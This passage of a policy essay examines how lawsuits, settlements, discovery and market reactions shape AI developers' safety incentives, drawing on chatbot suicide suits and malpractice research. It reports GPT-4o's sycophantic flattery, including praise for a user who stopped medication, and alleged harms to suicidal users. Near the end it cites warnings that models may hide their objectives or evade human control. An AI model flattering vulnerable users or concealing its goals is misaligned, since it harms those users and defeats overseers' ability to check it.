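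Courts find it difficult to divide responsibility when a third party misuses a product. OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn anyone about the gunman, according to Law360. If courts always accepted this defence, developers with poor monitoring would pay nothing for crimes they could have prevented, but if courts always rejected it, even developers with excellent monitoring would pay whenever a determined criminal got through. In Garcia's case, Conway took a middle course on duty. Florida law does not normally make one person responsible for another's suicide without custody of that person, but she held that a company has a duty when it creates a foreseeable risk that it is in a position to control. A court that applied this test to the shooting would rightly ask how much OpenAI could have foreseen from the gunman's conversations, but its answer would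 be hard to predict.

Ball proposes protecting certified developers from claims over misuse of their products. This would spare careful developers many false positives, but it would also prevent lawsuits that might have exposed a mistake by the certifier.

AI agents make it even harder to tell who is responsible. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, indicated that under American hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" of a computer. Mike Masnick points out in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might* (2026) that it is difficult to work out which person. The candidates could include the user who set the goal, the deployer and the developer.

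Arbitration clauses keep some disputes out of court. A user who accepts a service's terms may be agreeing to take any complaint to a private arbitrator, whose decision usually stays confidential. These clauses are weakest in the cases that have attracted the most attention, because a child can usually disown a contract, as Garcia did on her son's behalf, and a bystander never signed one. Courts also refuse to enforce some clauses. Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The clauses are therefore most likely to block lawsuits by adults who were hurt while using the product themselves.

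A settlement is real but weak evidence that a company was at fault, because a company may also settle when a trial would cost more. Studdert and colleagues found that, among malpractice claims resolved out of court, patients received money in 77% of those with an error and 34% of those without one. The amount is further evidence, since payments averaged about $522,000 with an error and $313,000 without one, but companies often insist on keeping it secret.

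### The unsettled law

A developer can also win or lose a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to how dangerous its product is. Many of these outcomes depend on whether a chatbot is a product, whether Section 230 protects it, and whether its output is free speech.

Florida's strict product liability applies only to products, and the legal authority its courts follow gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products, but they distinguish that content from the thing that delivers it. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver struck somebody, who blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The judge treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its design. Conway sorted Garcia's complaints in the same way, counting the absence of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters'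 human mannerisms as design. She accepted that conversations may have done the harm, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is weaker for a defect like a missing age check, which doesn't depend on what the chatbots write. But Garcia also complained that the characters typed "Uhm" to seem human, which is both a design choice and text. ChatGPT's tendency to agree with its users, an important issue in the suits against OpenAI, is at least as hard to classify.

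Defendants still contest the point. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Google asked a federal court in May 2026 to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability. Public reports do not yet mention a ruling on that motion or on OpenAI's similar argument in San Francisco.

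Conway's distinction can also favour cases where causation is harder to prove. The epilepsy suit has a fairly clear causal path, but it concerns information that ChatGPT gave, which her ruling would probably exclude from product liability. A claim about an addictive feature fits the ruling much better, even though the feature's effect on any one user is harder to prove. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observed in April 2026 that claims about a system's design are more likely to survive an early motion to dismiss than claims about publishing content. Lawyers therefore have a reason to describe every injury as a design defect, which makes complaints a poorer guide to what went wrong.

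Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what other people post there. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner argues that it fits chatbots badly because the model itself generates the harmful text. Even the magazine Reason, which credits Section 230 with enabling search engines and social media, regards the chatbot as the speaker. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, argues that the protection extends to generative AI, citing rulings that protected neutral features such as a site's recommendations of groups to join.

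A ruling in *Bouck*, a case about advertisements made with a platform's AI tools, supports the narrower view of Section 230. The judge let the case proceed on the theory that supplying such a tool can make the platform a creator of the content. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter caution that this was an early ruling on assumed facts and does not bind other courts. The social media cases have gone further. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and sent three cases to trial. Meta expects to win on appeal. If it does, chatbot developers will cite the decision, but they will still face the problem that their own models write the text.

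Free speech is probably the broadest defence, because it could defeat both negligence and product liability claims. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output was speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". In her view, speech has to express something, and the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together do so. She drew on a Supreme Court justice's suggestion that when a platform leaves decisions to an AI, it may be unclear whether any human has made an expressive choice.

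Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, since strings of words are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, also criticises the analysis as cursory and notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. Conway might have changed her mind later in the case, but the parties settled first. A company in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, so a settlement can prevent a higher court from considering the question. The question has come up again in the Florida shooting litigation, where a widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

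If OpenAI won a broad victory on free speech, a and b in the earlier formula would fall close to zero for harms that come from a chatbot's words. Careful and careless developers alike would then pay almost nothing for those harms.

### Many cases together

In principle, if people sue over one chatbot far more often than over another, the first may be less safe, even though any single suit could be mistaken. Medicine supports this, since malpractice claims are more common where negligence is more common. But such comparisons require many claims. To be reasonably sure that a 5% fall in claims was not chance, an observer would need roughly 3,000 claims before the improvement and nearly as many after it. Three thousand is close to the number of malpractice claims in all of New York State in 1984.

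AI suits are much rarer, and some of them are copies. In the invented example, one suit raises the probability that a release is unsafe to 25%, while eight independent suits would raise it to 99.9%. The eight state suits against OpenAI are far from independent, because the states share lawyers and long passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix also suggest that August's settlement with Meta encouraged the states. A settlement by another company can therefore lead to more suits against OpenAI even if ChatGPT has not become more dangerous. One event can also produce several suits. Different law firms brought the state and federal cases over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

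The claims must also be comparable. The first 12 cases in the San Francisco group involve a mix of delusions, suicides and general psychological decline, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A safeguard that prevented one of these harms might not prevent the others, so a change in the total number of cases would not show which safeguard had worked.

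Comparing products by their lawsuits also requires knowing how many people use each one. The San Francisco group had 33 suits in December 2026, and ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025, or about one suit for every 21 million users. Character Technologies agreed to settle five cases and had about 20 million users, or one case for every 4 million. On these figures, Character.AI drew suits at about five times ChatGPT's rate. It may have been more dangerous, but its users may also have been younger or talked for longer, the companies may count users differently, and neither count of suits is complete. A fair comparison would need hours of use by age and by model, which the developers know but outsiders mostly do not.

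Finally, measuring how accurate lawsuits are requires knowing how the cases ended and whether they deserved to end that way. Studdert and colleagues could do this for malpractice claims only because five insurers gave them access to closed files, including those of settled claims, and doctors spent an average of 1.6 hours reviewing each one. A similar audit of chatbot claims would need the conversations, the developer's test results and the settlement amounts. Reviewers might still often disagree. When a second doctor reviewed some of the malpractice files, agreement about whether there had been an error was good for surgery but much weaker for missed or delayed diagnoses. Deciding whether a chatbot's replies contributed to a suicide is likely to be harder than identifying either kind of error.

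## What companies learn from being sued, and what they avoid learning

The number of lawsuits against a company is a poor measure of how dangerous its product is, but the company can still learn from a single suit how an injury happened. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, has studied how hospitals and police departments learn from suits in this way. Her 2015 paper, *Introspection Through Litigation*, compares a lawsuit to an audit that the company did not ask for, conducted by an unhappy customer.

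### What internal reports miss

A large organisation can know surprisingly little about its own conduct, because the people who see a mistake seldom set policy and have reasons not to report it. They may want to protect a colleague, run out of time, or think of such mistakes as part of the job. Reporting systems also have gaps. Some police departments, for example, don't require an officer to file a report after hitting somebody with a flashlight, though he would almost certainly have to file one after firing a gun.

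For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), Schwartz surveyed hospital staff who manage risk and patient safety, and held 35 interviews. Of those who answered the question, 58% said that more than one claim in ten alleged negligence they had not known about. Many of these claims involved missed or late diagnoses. If a doctor reads an X-ray as normal and the patient is found to have lung cancer three years later, nobody files a report at the time of the X-ray because nobody knows of the mistake. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, almost a quarter of malpractice claims alleged errors in diagnosis or treatment, compared with 1.1% of staff incident reports. The slowness of lawsuits helps here because the claim arrives after the harm has become visible.

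The survey figures may be too high. Only 413 of more than 5,000 people replied, and those who find claims useful may have been more likely to reply. Some of the unfamiliar allegations must also have been unfounded.

Discovery in a lawsuit can reveal faults that a company's own engineers have missed. From 2002, General Motors fitted some cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch but reportedly told nobody, and the new switch kept the old part number. GM's investigators then could not work out why older Chevrolet Cobalts stalled and newer ones did not. In 2011 the parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in a 2005 Cobalt, sued the company. Their expert took her switch apart, compared it with a new one from a dealer, and found the difference. Neither GM's investigators nor the federal regulator's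 had taken this simple step. According to Schwartz, this finding led to a recall of 2.6 million cars.

Unlike a hospital or a carmaker, an AI developer often has a complete record of what its product did, but it usually doesn't know what happened afterward. OpenAI may have stored a conversation about suicide without knowing whether the user died. A legal complaint links the conversation to the death, much as a malpractice claim links an old X-ray to a later cancer. The developer can then search for similar conversations among its other users far more quickly than a hospital could re-examine its X-rays.

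### Who uses the information

Most hospitals review the claims against them for lessons, but few police departments do. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, Schwartz found that officials rarely had much useful information about suits against their officers and that some departments systematically ignored what they had. *Monell's Untapped Potential* (Schwartz 2025) reports that many departments still do not investigate plaintiffs' allegations. These departments miss a good deal of information, because litigation files are far more complete than their own, according to people who have compared the two.

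Schwartz suggests that an organisation learns from lawsuits only if it has a reason to improve, believes that lawsuits contain useful information, and employs people to study them. Hospitals mostly meet these conditions. About three-quarters pay malpractice claims against their doctors out of their own funds. Since the influential 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, they have also tended to look for the causes of errors in faulty systems as well as in individual doctors. In many cities, by contrast, the police department pays nothing when it loses a suit, because the money comes from the city's general funds. Some police chiefs may also think that a few violations are unavoidable in fighting crime.

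The few police departments that study the lawsuits against them mostly began doing so under legal or political pressure. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) describes how these departments allow for the bias and slowness of litigation. They collect information at every stage of a case, compare it with other sources, and bring in independent auditors. One department noticed a cluster of suits over head injuries involving the night shift at a single station. After retraining and closer supervision, officers there hit fewer people on the head and the suits declined.

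There is less research on what companies that sell products learn from lawsuits. Schwartz cites a 1983 study by George Eads and Peter Reuter, in which manufacturers regarded product liability suits as essentially random. The two companies with the most suits had taken steps to keep litigation from influencing their designs. AI developers pay their own damages, so they have the same reason to learn from lawsuits as hospitals do. But a developer that sees lawsuits as bad luck, or as an unavoidable result of serving hundreds of millions of people, may leave them to its lawyers, and the people who train its models would then learn little from the suits.

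### The anaesthesia claims

The best-known attempt to learn from lawsuits began in 1983, when the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists started a study of closed malpractice claims, meaning those that had ended. Thirty-five insurers opened their files to volunteer anaesthetists, who recorded what had gone wrong in each case.

About a third of the early claims involved breathing problems. Typically the patient received too little air, or the anaesthetist put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of these injuries. They also found that some healthy patients under spinal anaesthesia had sudden cardiac arrests, which were too rare for any one hospital to recognise as a pattern. By the early 1990s the society's standards called for a device that measures oxygen in the blood and a carbon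 dioxide test to confirm the tube was in the right place.

Anaesthetic errors fell steeply in the project's first ten years, but the project probably deserves only part of the credit that Schwartz reports it received for making anaesthesia safer. Harvard's hospitals had adopted strict monitoring in 1985, before the project published its main findings, and drugs, equipment and training were also improving. In 2006 the project's own researchers reported that the proportion of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had been falling since 1975, and that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors. This doesn't prove that the monitors failed to save lives, because the researchers measured a proportion of claims, not a death rate. The project provides stronger evidence that researchers can use claims to find the causes of injuries than that doing so reduces deaths.

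It also depended on competitors sharing their files. The 33 suits against OpenAI in San Francisco could support a small study of the same kind, since many plaintiffs have complete transcripts. Rare failures would show up only if several developers contributed their cases.

### Facts for everybody else

A lawsuit may inform the public even if it teaches a company's leaders nothing. Executives who hid the dangers of asbestos and tobacco already knew about them, but customers, investors and regulators needed plaintiffs to explain them.

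Shapira (2016) argues in *Reputation Through Litigation* that outsiders are bad at judging a company when bad news breaks, because they know little about what happened, the press emphasises whatever attracts readers, and the company tries to shift the blame. Litigation gives them what he calls a second opinion. Emails disclosed in discovery, for example, may show what top managers knew and when, and whether the problem was an isolated mistake or a habit. Like Goldberg and Zipursky, Shapira therefore warns that market pressure might weaken if nobody could sue. He concedes that companies can distort this information too, and that journalists choose which parts of it to report.

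How much plaintiffs uncover depends partly on what they have to prove. Ramakrishnan notes that a plaintiff who must show fault has more reason to investigate a company's decisions. He cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls. He expects AI plaintiffs to investigate even where the law makes proof easier, because evidence of serious wrongdoing brings larger damages.

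The first AI injury suits support him, but so far the public has learned more from the complaints than from internal documents. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The Adams estate also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short. These are still allegations, but if emails confirm them, they will be the kind of facts that Shapira has in mind.

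Some of the most revealing testimony about an AI company has come from a business dispute. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memo he wrote for its independent directors, which criticised Sam Altman's honesty as a manager. Musk can afford years of litigation, but a grieving family that receives a reasonable offer will often settle before anyone testifies.

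Much of what discovery produces never becomes public, as Garcia found with her son's last messages. Courts commonly issue protective orders limiting who may see the documents, and cases usually settle before either side presents them at trial. This secrecy can delay a remedy. GM settled confidentially with the Meltons in September 2013 but did not begin its recall until the following February, so for several months people kept driving cars with a fault that GM's lawyers had reason to know about. A defendant can still learn from its own sealed files, but other developers cannot use them to check whether they have the same problem.

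### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan thinks that liability can also suppress information. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid finding out that their products are dangerous, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them another, because test records give plaintiffs evidence that the product can cause the injury in question. The records may also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive, once they find one worrying result, not to look further or publish.

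Publishing an honest safety report can similarly expose a developer to liability for more harms. A developer is normally not liable for a criminal's use of its model if the misuse was unforeseeable, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts are more likely to consider misuse foreseeable if AI companies have acknowledged the possibility.

An example with invented numbers shows when a developer is most tempted not to test. Suppose a test costs $0.2 million and there is a 20% chance that the model has a certain fault. If the developer releases a faulty model without knowing about the fault, it expects to pay $5 million in damages. If it tests, finds the fault and releases the model anyway, it expects to pay $15 million, because the test results help plaintiffs prove their case and win punitive damages.

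| If the test finds the fault | Developer's best response | Expected gain or loss from testing |
|---|---|---|
| A $1 million repair removes it | repair | gain of $0.6 million |
| No repair exists, and cancelling the release would cost $20 million | release anyway | loss of $2.2 million |

A developer that considers only its own costs will run the test in the first case and skip it in the second. Liability therefore encourages research into faults that developers know how to repair and discourages it for faults that nobody can repair yet. If punitive damages were high enough to make cancelling the release cheaper than going ahead, the public would be safer after a bad result, but the developer would have even more reason to skip the test.

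Ramakrishnan believes the problem is worse in AI than elsewhere. Regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to report or test for hazards, but American law puts much less of this pressure on AI developers. Expertise and the most advanced systems are also concentrated in a few companies, so society depends on them to discover the dangers. The gravest risks, such as AI systems that evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. He thinks gathering better evidence about these risks may be the most urgent task in AI governance, and finds it "quite disturbing" that tort law, the only general law that governs AI development, can hinder that work. Replacing negligence with strict liability would not remove the problem, because proof that a developer's system caused harm would then cost the developer more.

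### How far the law offsets the temptation

Failure to test can itself be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how criminals could use it, and they think a court could plausibly hold the company liable for the resulting damage. A plaintiff would also have to show that the missing test would have prevented the injury, but Ramakrishnan says courts often relax this requirement when the harm is exactly what the omitted precaution was meant to prevent.

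This is a good reply for familiar hazards. After several suicides and dozens of lawsuits, a developer could hardly justify not having tested how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. The reply is weaker for dangers that no company tests for yet, which are the ones society most needs information about, because a plaintiff could not cite industry practice and might struggle to show that a careful developer would have looked for them.

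The law of evidence gives some protection to companies that improve their products. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect, but allows other uses, such as showing that the measure was feasible if the company denies it. California's version is narrower, because the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability. The Raines could therefore try to use OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that ChatGPT was defective, but not that the company was negligent. Federal courts have also generally held that Rule 407 covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it, so companies have more reason to fear writing down what caused a fault than correcting it.

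Test results can also help a defendant. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that its public safety scorecard showed the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, which is difficult to argue without a record of tests. Because only good results help, a developer thinking about future lawsuits has reason to run the usual tests, choose ones its model is likely to pass, and publish the scores.

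Hospitals provide the best evidence that fear of lawsuits need not stop people from discussing errors. Schwartz cites studies that found no meaningful correlation between the threat of litigation and doctors' failure to report errors, and her interviewees said that hospitals had become more open with patients and staff. They attributed this partly to laws that require disclosure, evidence that apologizing reduces legal costs, and rules that keep internal discussions of errors confidential. These confidentiality rules protect medical reviews but not an AI developer's test results. Hospitals' experience supports Ramakrishnan on one point, since openness grew where the law required and protected it.

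It is harder to tell whether legal risk has changed what AI developers test or publish, because companies seldom announce that they have dropped a study. The closest example comes from social media. In a court filing made public in November 2025, school districts alleged that Meta ended a research project after its 2020 study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed. Even if the school districts are right, bad publicity may have worried the company more than lawsuits did. Still, the study has become evidence against Meta, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to do such research.

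AI developers do publish some alarming findings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. But announcing a dangerous capability also advertises how good the model is. A finding that a chatbot deepens some users' delusions has no such commercial value, so the disincentive Ramakrishnan describes should be stronger in such cases.

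Legislatures could penalize developers that avoid learning about the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone and has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose such incidents, or has not hired independent investigators. Schwartz similarly proposes that cities be liable if their police departments ignore what lawsuits reveal. She admits that departments might respond with a minimal policy that satisfies the courts and changes little, and developers could do the same. Ramakrishnan considers extra damages no substitute for a law that requires developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision. The damages would also apply only after somebody had been hurt and had won a lawsuit, so a developer would have little reason to study a danger if it did not expect anyone to trace the harm to its model.

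## How customers and investors respond to safety failures

Customers can leave a company the day they lose confidence in it, without hiring a lawyer or proving what caused an injury, and investors can sell their shares within minutes. Reputation could therefore give developers much faster feedback than courts do, if customers and investors can see the danger and care about it.

### What makes a good name worth keeping

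In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a company will keep its promises about quality if no court enforces them. In their model, customers cannot judge a product until they have used it, so a company can sell a poor version at the price of a good one. It can do this only once, because every customer then hears about it and stops buying.

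The company compares the profit from cheating with the profit it would lose afterwards. Let H be the yearly profit from honest production, C the profit from a year of cheating, and r the company's discount rate. Honest production is worth H/r, since the profit continues indefinitely, and cheating is worth C/(1+r). The company stays honest if

C/H < (1+r)/r

At a discount rate of 15%, a year of cheating has to earn more than 7.67 times an honest year's profit before it pays.

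The profit from honest dealing must also be above zero. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, the company has no future profit to lose and will cheat even though every customer will find out. Buyers who understand this won't pay extra for promised quality, so nobody supplies it. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers have to pay a premium to make honesty worthwhile for the company. They quote Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal or greater skill because people trusted them with precious metals.

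Customers' responses can keep an AI product safe only if customers can tell that the product is unsafe and who made it. They must also be harmed by it themselves or care about the people who are, and they must have an alternative. The developer must value future profit enough to give up a quick gain.

Slow detection and strong rivals both weaken the incentive. The table uses invented numbers and a 15% discount rate. It assumes that cheating earns C every year until customers find out, and that the company may lose its market to a rival in any year after the first, whether or not it cheats.

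| Customers find out after | Yearly chance of losing the market anyway | Cheating pays if C/H is above |
|---|---|---|
| one year | none | 7.67 |
| three years | none | 2.92 |
| one year | 40% | 2.09 |
| three years | 40% | 1.17 |

In the last row, the company will cut corners for any increase in profit above 17%. A developer that expects the first company with much more capable AI to take most of the market is closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Like the care model, this model fails when a developer doesn't know that its product is dangerous.

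### Reading reputation in share prices

Economists usually measure the cost of a damaged reputation with an event study. They estimate how a company's share price normally moves with the market, predict how it would have moved if the bad news had not broken, and attribute the difference between the predicted and actual movement to the news.

Suppose the shares of a $10 billion company usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. On a day when the market falls 2%, they should fall 3%. If they fall 8% after news of a safety failure, the news has cost shareholders the other 5%, or $500 million. If investors expect the company to pay $200 million in fines, damages and repairs, the remaining $300 million is the reputational penalty, the value the company loses because customers, investors or partners trust it less.

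In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman studied American recalls of drugs and cars. A drug recall cost shareholders about 6% of the company's value on average, far more than the direct costs of the recall, such as destroying the drugs. Carmakers' shareholders also lost more than the direct costs. Competitors' shares tended to fall too, which suggests that a company's mistakes can lower the value of more careful rivals.

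In 1988, George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls, but not the drug recalls. After correcting problems in the data, they found little evidence that a recall lowered the carmaker's share price. It is plausible that drug recalls hurt shares more, since many car recalls concern minor faults that a dealer repairs for free, while a patient who has lost confidence in a drug can often take another.

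In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell by about 2.2% after crashes that were its fault but showed no significant reaction to crashes that were not. Part of the fall reflected higher insurance premiums, and the rest seems to have been lost trust. Investors thus distinguished careless airlines from unlucky ones better than malpractice claims identify careless doctors.

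Investors may correctly penalize a company for a safety failure, but by too little. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) that shareholders lost much less after a serious accident than the accident cost society. On that evidence, investors' reactions alone would not make an airline careful enough.

### Harm to strangers

Passengers are an airline's customers. The results look very different when the victims never deal with the company.

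In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus 36 cents to legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation.

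*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, is a similar study of 478 violations. The companies' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, so there was almost no reputational penalty. A polluter's customers get the same goods as before, so they have less reason to demand better terms than investors who have been cheated by false accounts.

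Financial misreporting and pollution differ in other ways too, so a comparison within one industry is more convincing. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial firms that regulators had punished. They found a reputational loss of nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but none when it had hurt third parties.

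An AI case from January 2026 fits this pattern. People were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Several governments reacted within days. On 6 January, while the scandal was unfolding, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had presumably agreed terms before the story grew, but the scandal did not stop the deal. SpaceX, which took over xAI a month later, raised another $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business, so the sum is a poor measure of what they thought of Grok. The women in the photographs could not put pressure on xAI by withholding purchases, and the users who made the images had little reason to, since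 they had received what they asked for.

### GPT-4o, flattery and attachment

Users can get a developer to fix a fault quickly when it annoys them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Amid complaints and mockery, OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Users could see the flattery, had to put up with it themselves, and could easily have moved to another chatbot. By comparison, four months passed between Adam Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit.

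Users had also helped cause the fault. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it after a small trial suggested that users liked it. People apparently enjoyed the flattery in single answers and objected only when it became blatant.

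Milder flattery could please people in user tests without embarrassing the company. The lawsuits over GPT-4o allege something like this. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so he cannot have used the version that the public rejected. Users' complaints led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery, but they are not evidence that the remaining model was safe for a suicidal teenager.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after users protested its replacement by GPT-5, which the company said was less prone to flattery. The protesters were therefore resisting a change in the safer direction. Many found GPT-5 cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of those users campaigned against the removal, even though several families had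 by then sued over deaths that they blamed on the model.

If the families are right, the users most attached to GPT-4o included some of those it put at most risk. Customer feedback is misleading in that case, because customers experience emotional dependence as a sign that the product is good. OpenAI kept the model available for six months, so even a small group of loyal customers can keep a disputed product on the market longer.

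None of this seems to have hurt ChatGPT's overall popularity. Its weekly users grew by about 40% between March and August 2025, a period that includes the withdrawn update. Growth might have been faster otherwise, but a developer watching this total would hardly have noticed a problem.

### When customers object to safeguards

Customers can also push a developer to remove protections. In September 2026, Anthropic updated its two most capable Claude models after customers complained about how often the models refused requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work roughly 60% less often.

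These changes did not necessarily make the models more dangerous, because a better filter can let through more honest questions without letting through more harmful ones. But a biologist sees every refusal of a harmless question, while nobody outside the company sees a safeguard stop someone from planning an attack. Customers who complain therefore press the developer to refuse fewer harmless questions, but hardly anyone presses it to let fewer harmful ones through.

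The pressure may have improved the safeguards in one respect. Anthropic had required business customers to let it store their data so that it could monitor for misuse. It replaced this requirement with a system designed to monitor use without storing the data. If the new system works as well, it gives customers more privacy without reducing the public's protection.

The American government punished Anthropic more severely for limiting how its models could be used. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By June the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026).

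Other customers more than made up for the loss. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter alone it was $16.8 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers even this disappointing by the company's standards. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) mentions several Claude models that people disliked, an impressive rival from OpenAI, and the rules on storing data. If this one commentator is right, customers objected to weaker models and a safety measure, not to a safety failure.

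Customers also have cheaper alternatives with fewer limits. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, wonders whether American developers will relax their guardrails as they compete with Chinese open models. Under Klein and Leffler's model, cheap competition also reduces the premium that customers pay for a trusted name, so a developer would lose less by betraying their trust.

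### Share prices after AI incidents

Event studies of AI incidents are rare, partly because they rely on public share prices. Of the leading developers, OpenAI is still private, and Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026. At a company like Alphabet, Google's owner, even a serious chatbot failure affects only a small part of the business.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, which would have lowered the share price before the incident. The fall on the day would then understate the full penalty, but it would also give managers a weaker signal when the failure happened.

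AI companies also affect one another's share prices, which makes such studies harder. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the consultancy Brattle, gives the example of two chipmakers, Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel raises AMD's share price, an index that includes AMD is no longer a neutral benchmark for Intel. The same problem would arise if customers who left one AI developer moved to another.

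The best-known market reaction to an AI error had little to do with safety. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its value in a day after its chatbot Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong in an advertisement. The error hurt nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. Google may have learned from the fall to check its demonstrations, but it could equally have learned to hurry.

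Investors take failures seriously if they can imagine them costing money. Mark Malek, chief investment officer of the brokerage Siebert, said in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he worries much more about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Its shares fell steeply within days but recovered within a year, and the company kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers. Replacing security software across a large organisation is a lot of work, so angry customers may stay.

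### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic gave investors an unusually frank account of its risks in its prospectus, published in October 2026. A company must issue a prospectus before it first sells shares to the public. A warning in this document carries more weight than one in an essay or interview because the company makes it to potential investors and is legally liable for it, as the news site The State of AI points out.

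Anthropic wrote that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its staff shared this concern. It described its safeguards as "incomplete" and admitted that people had got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also expected that it might become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because the models were getting better at concealing their objectives.

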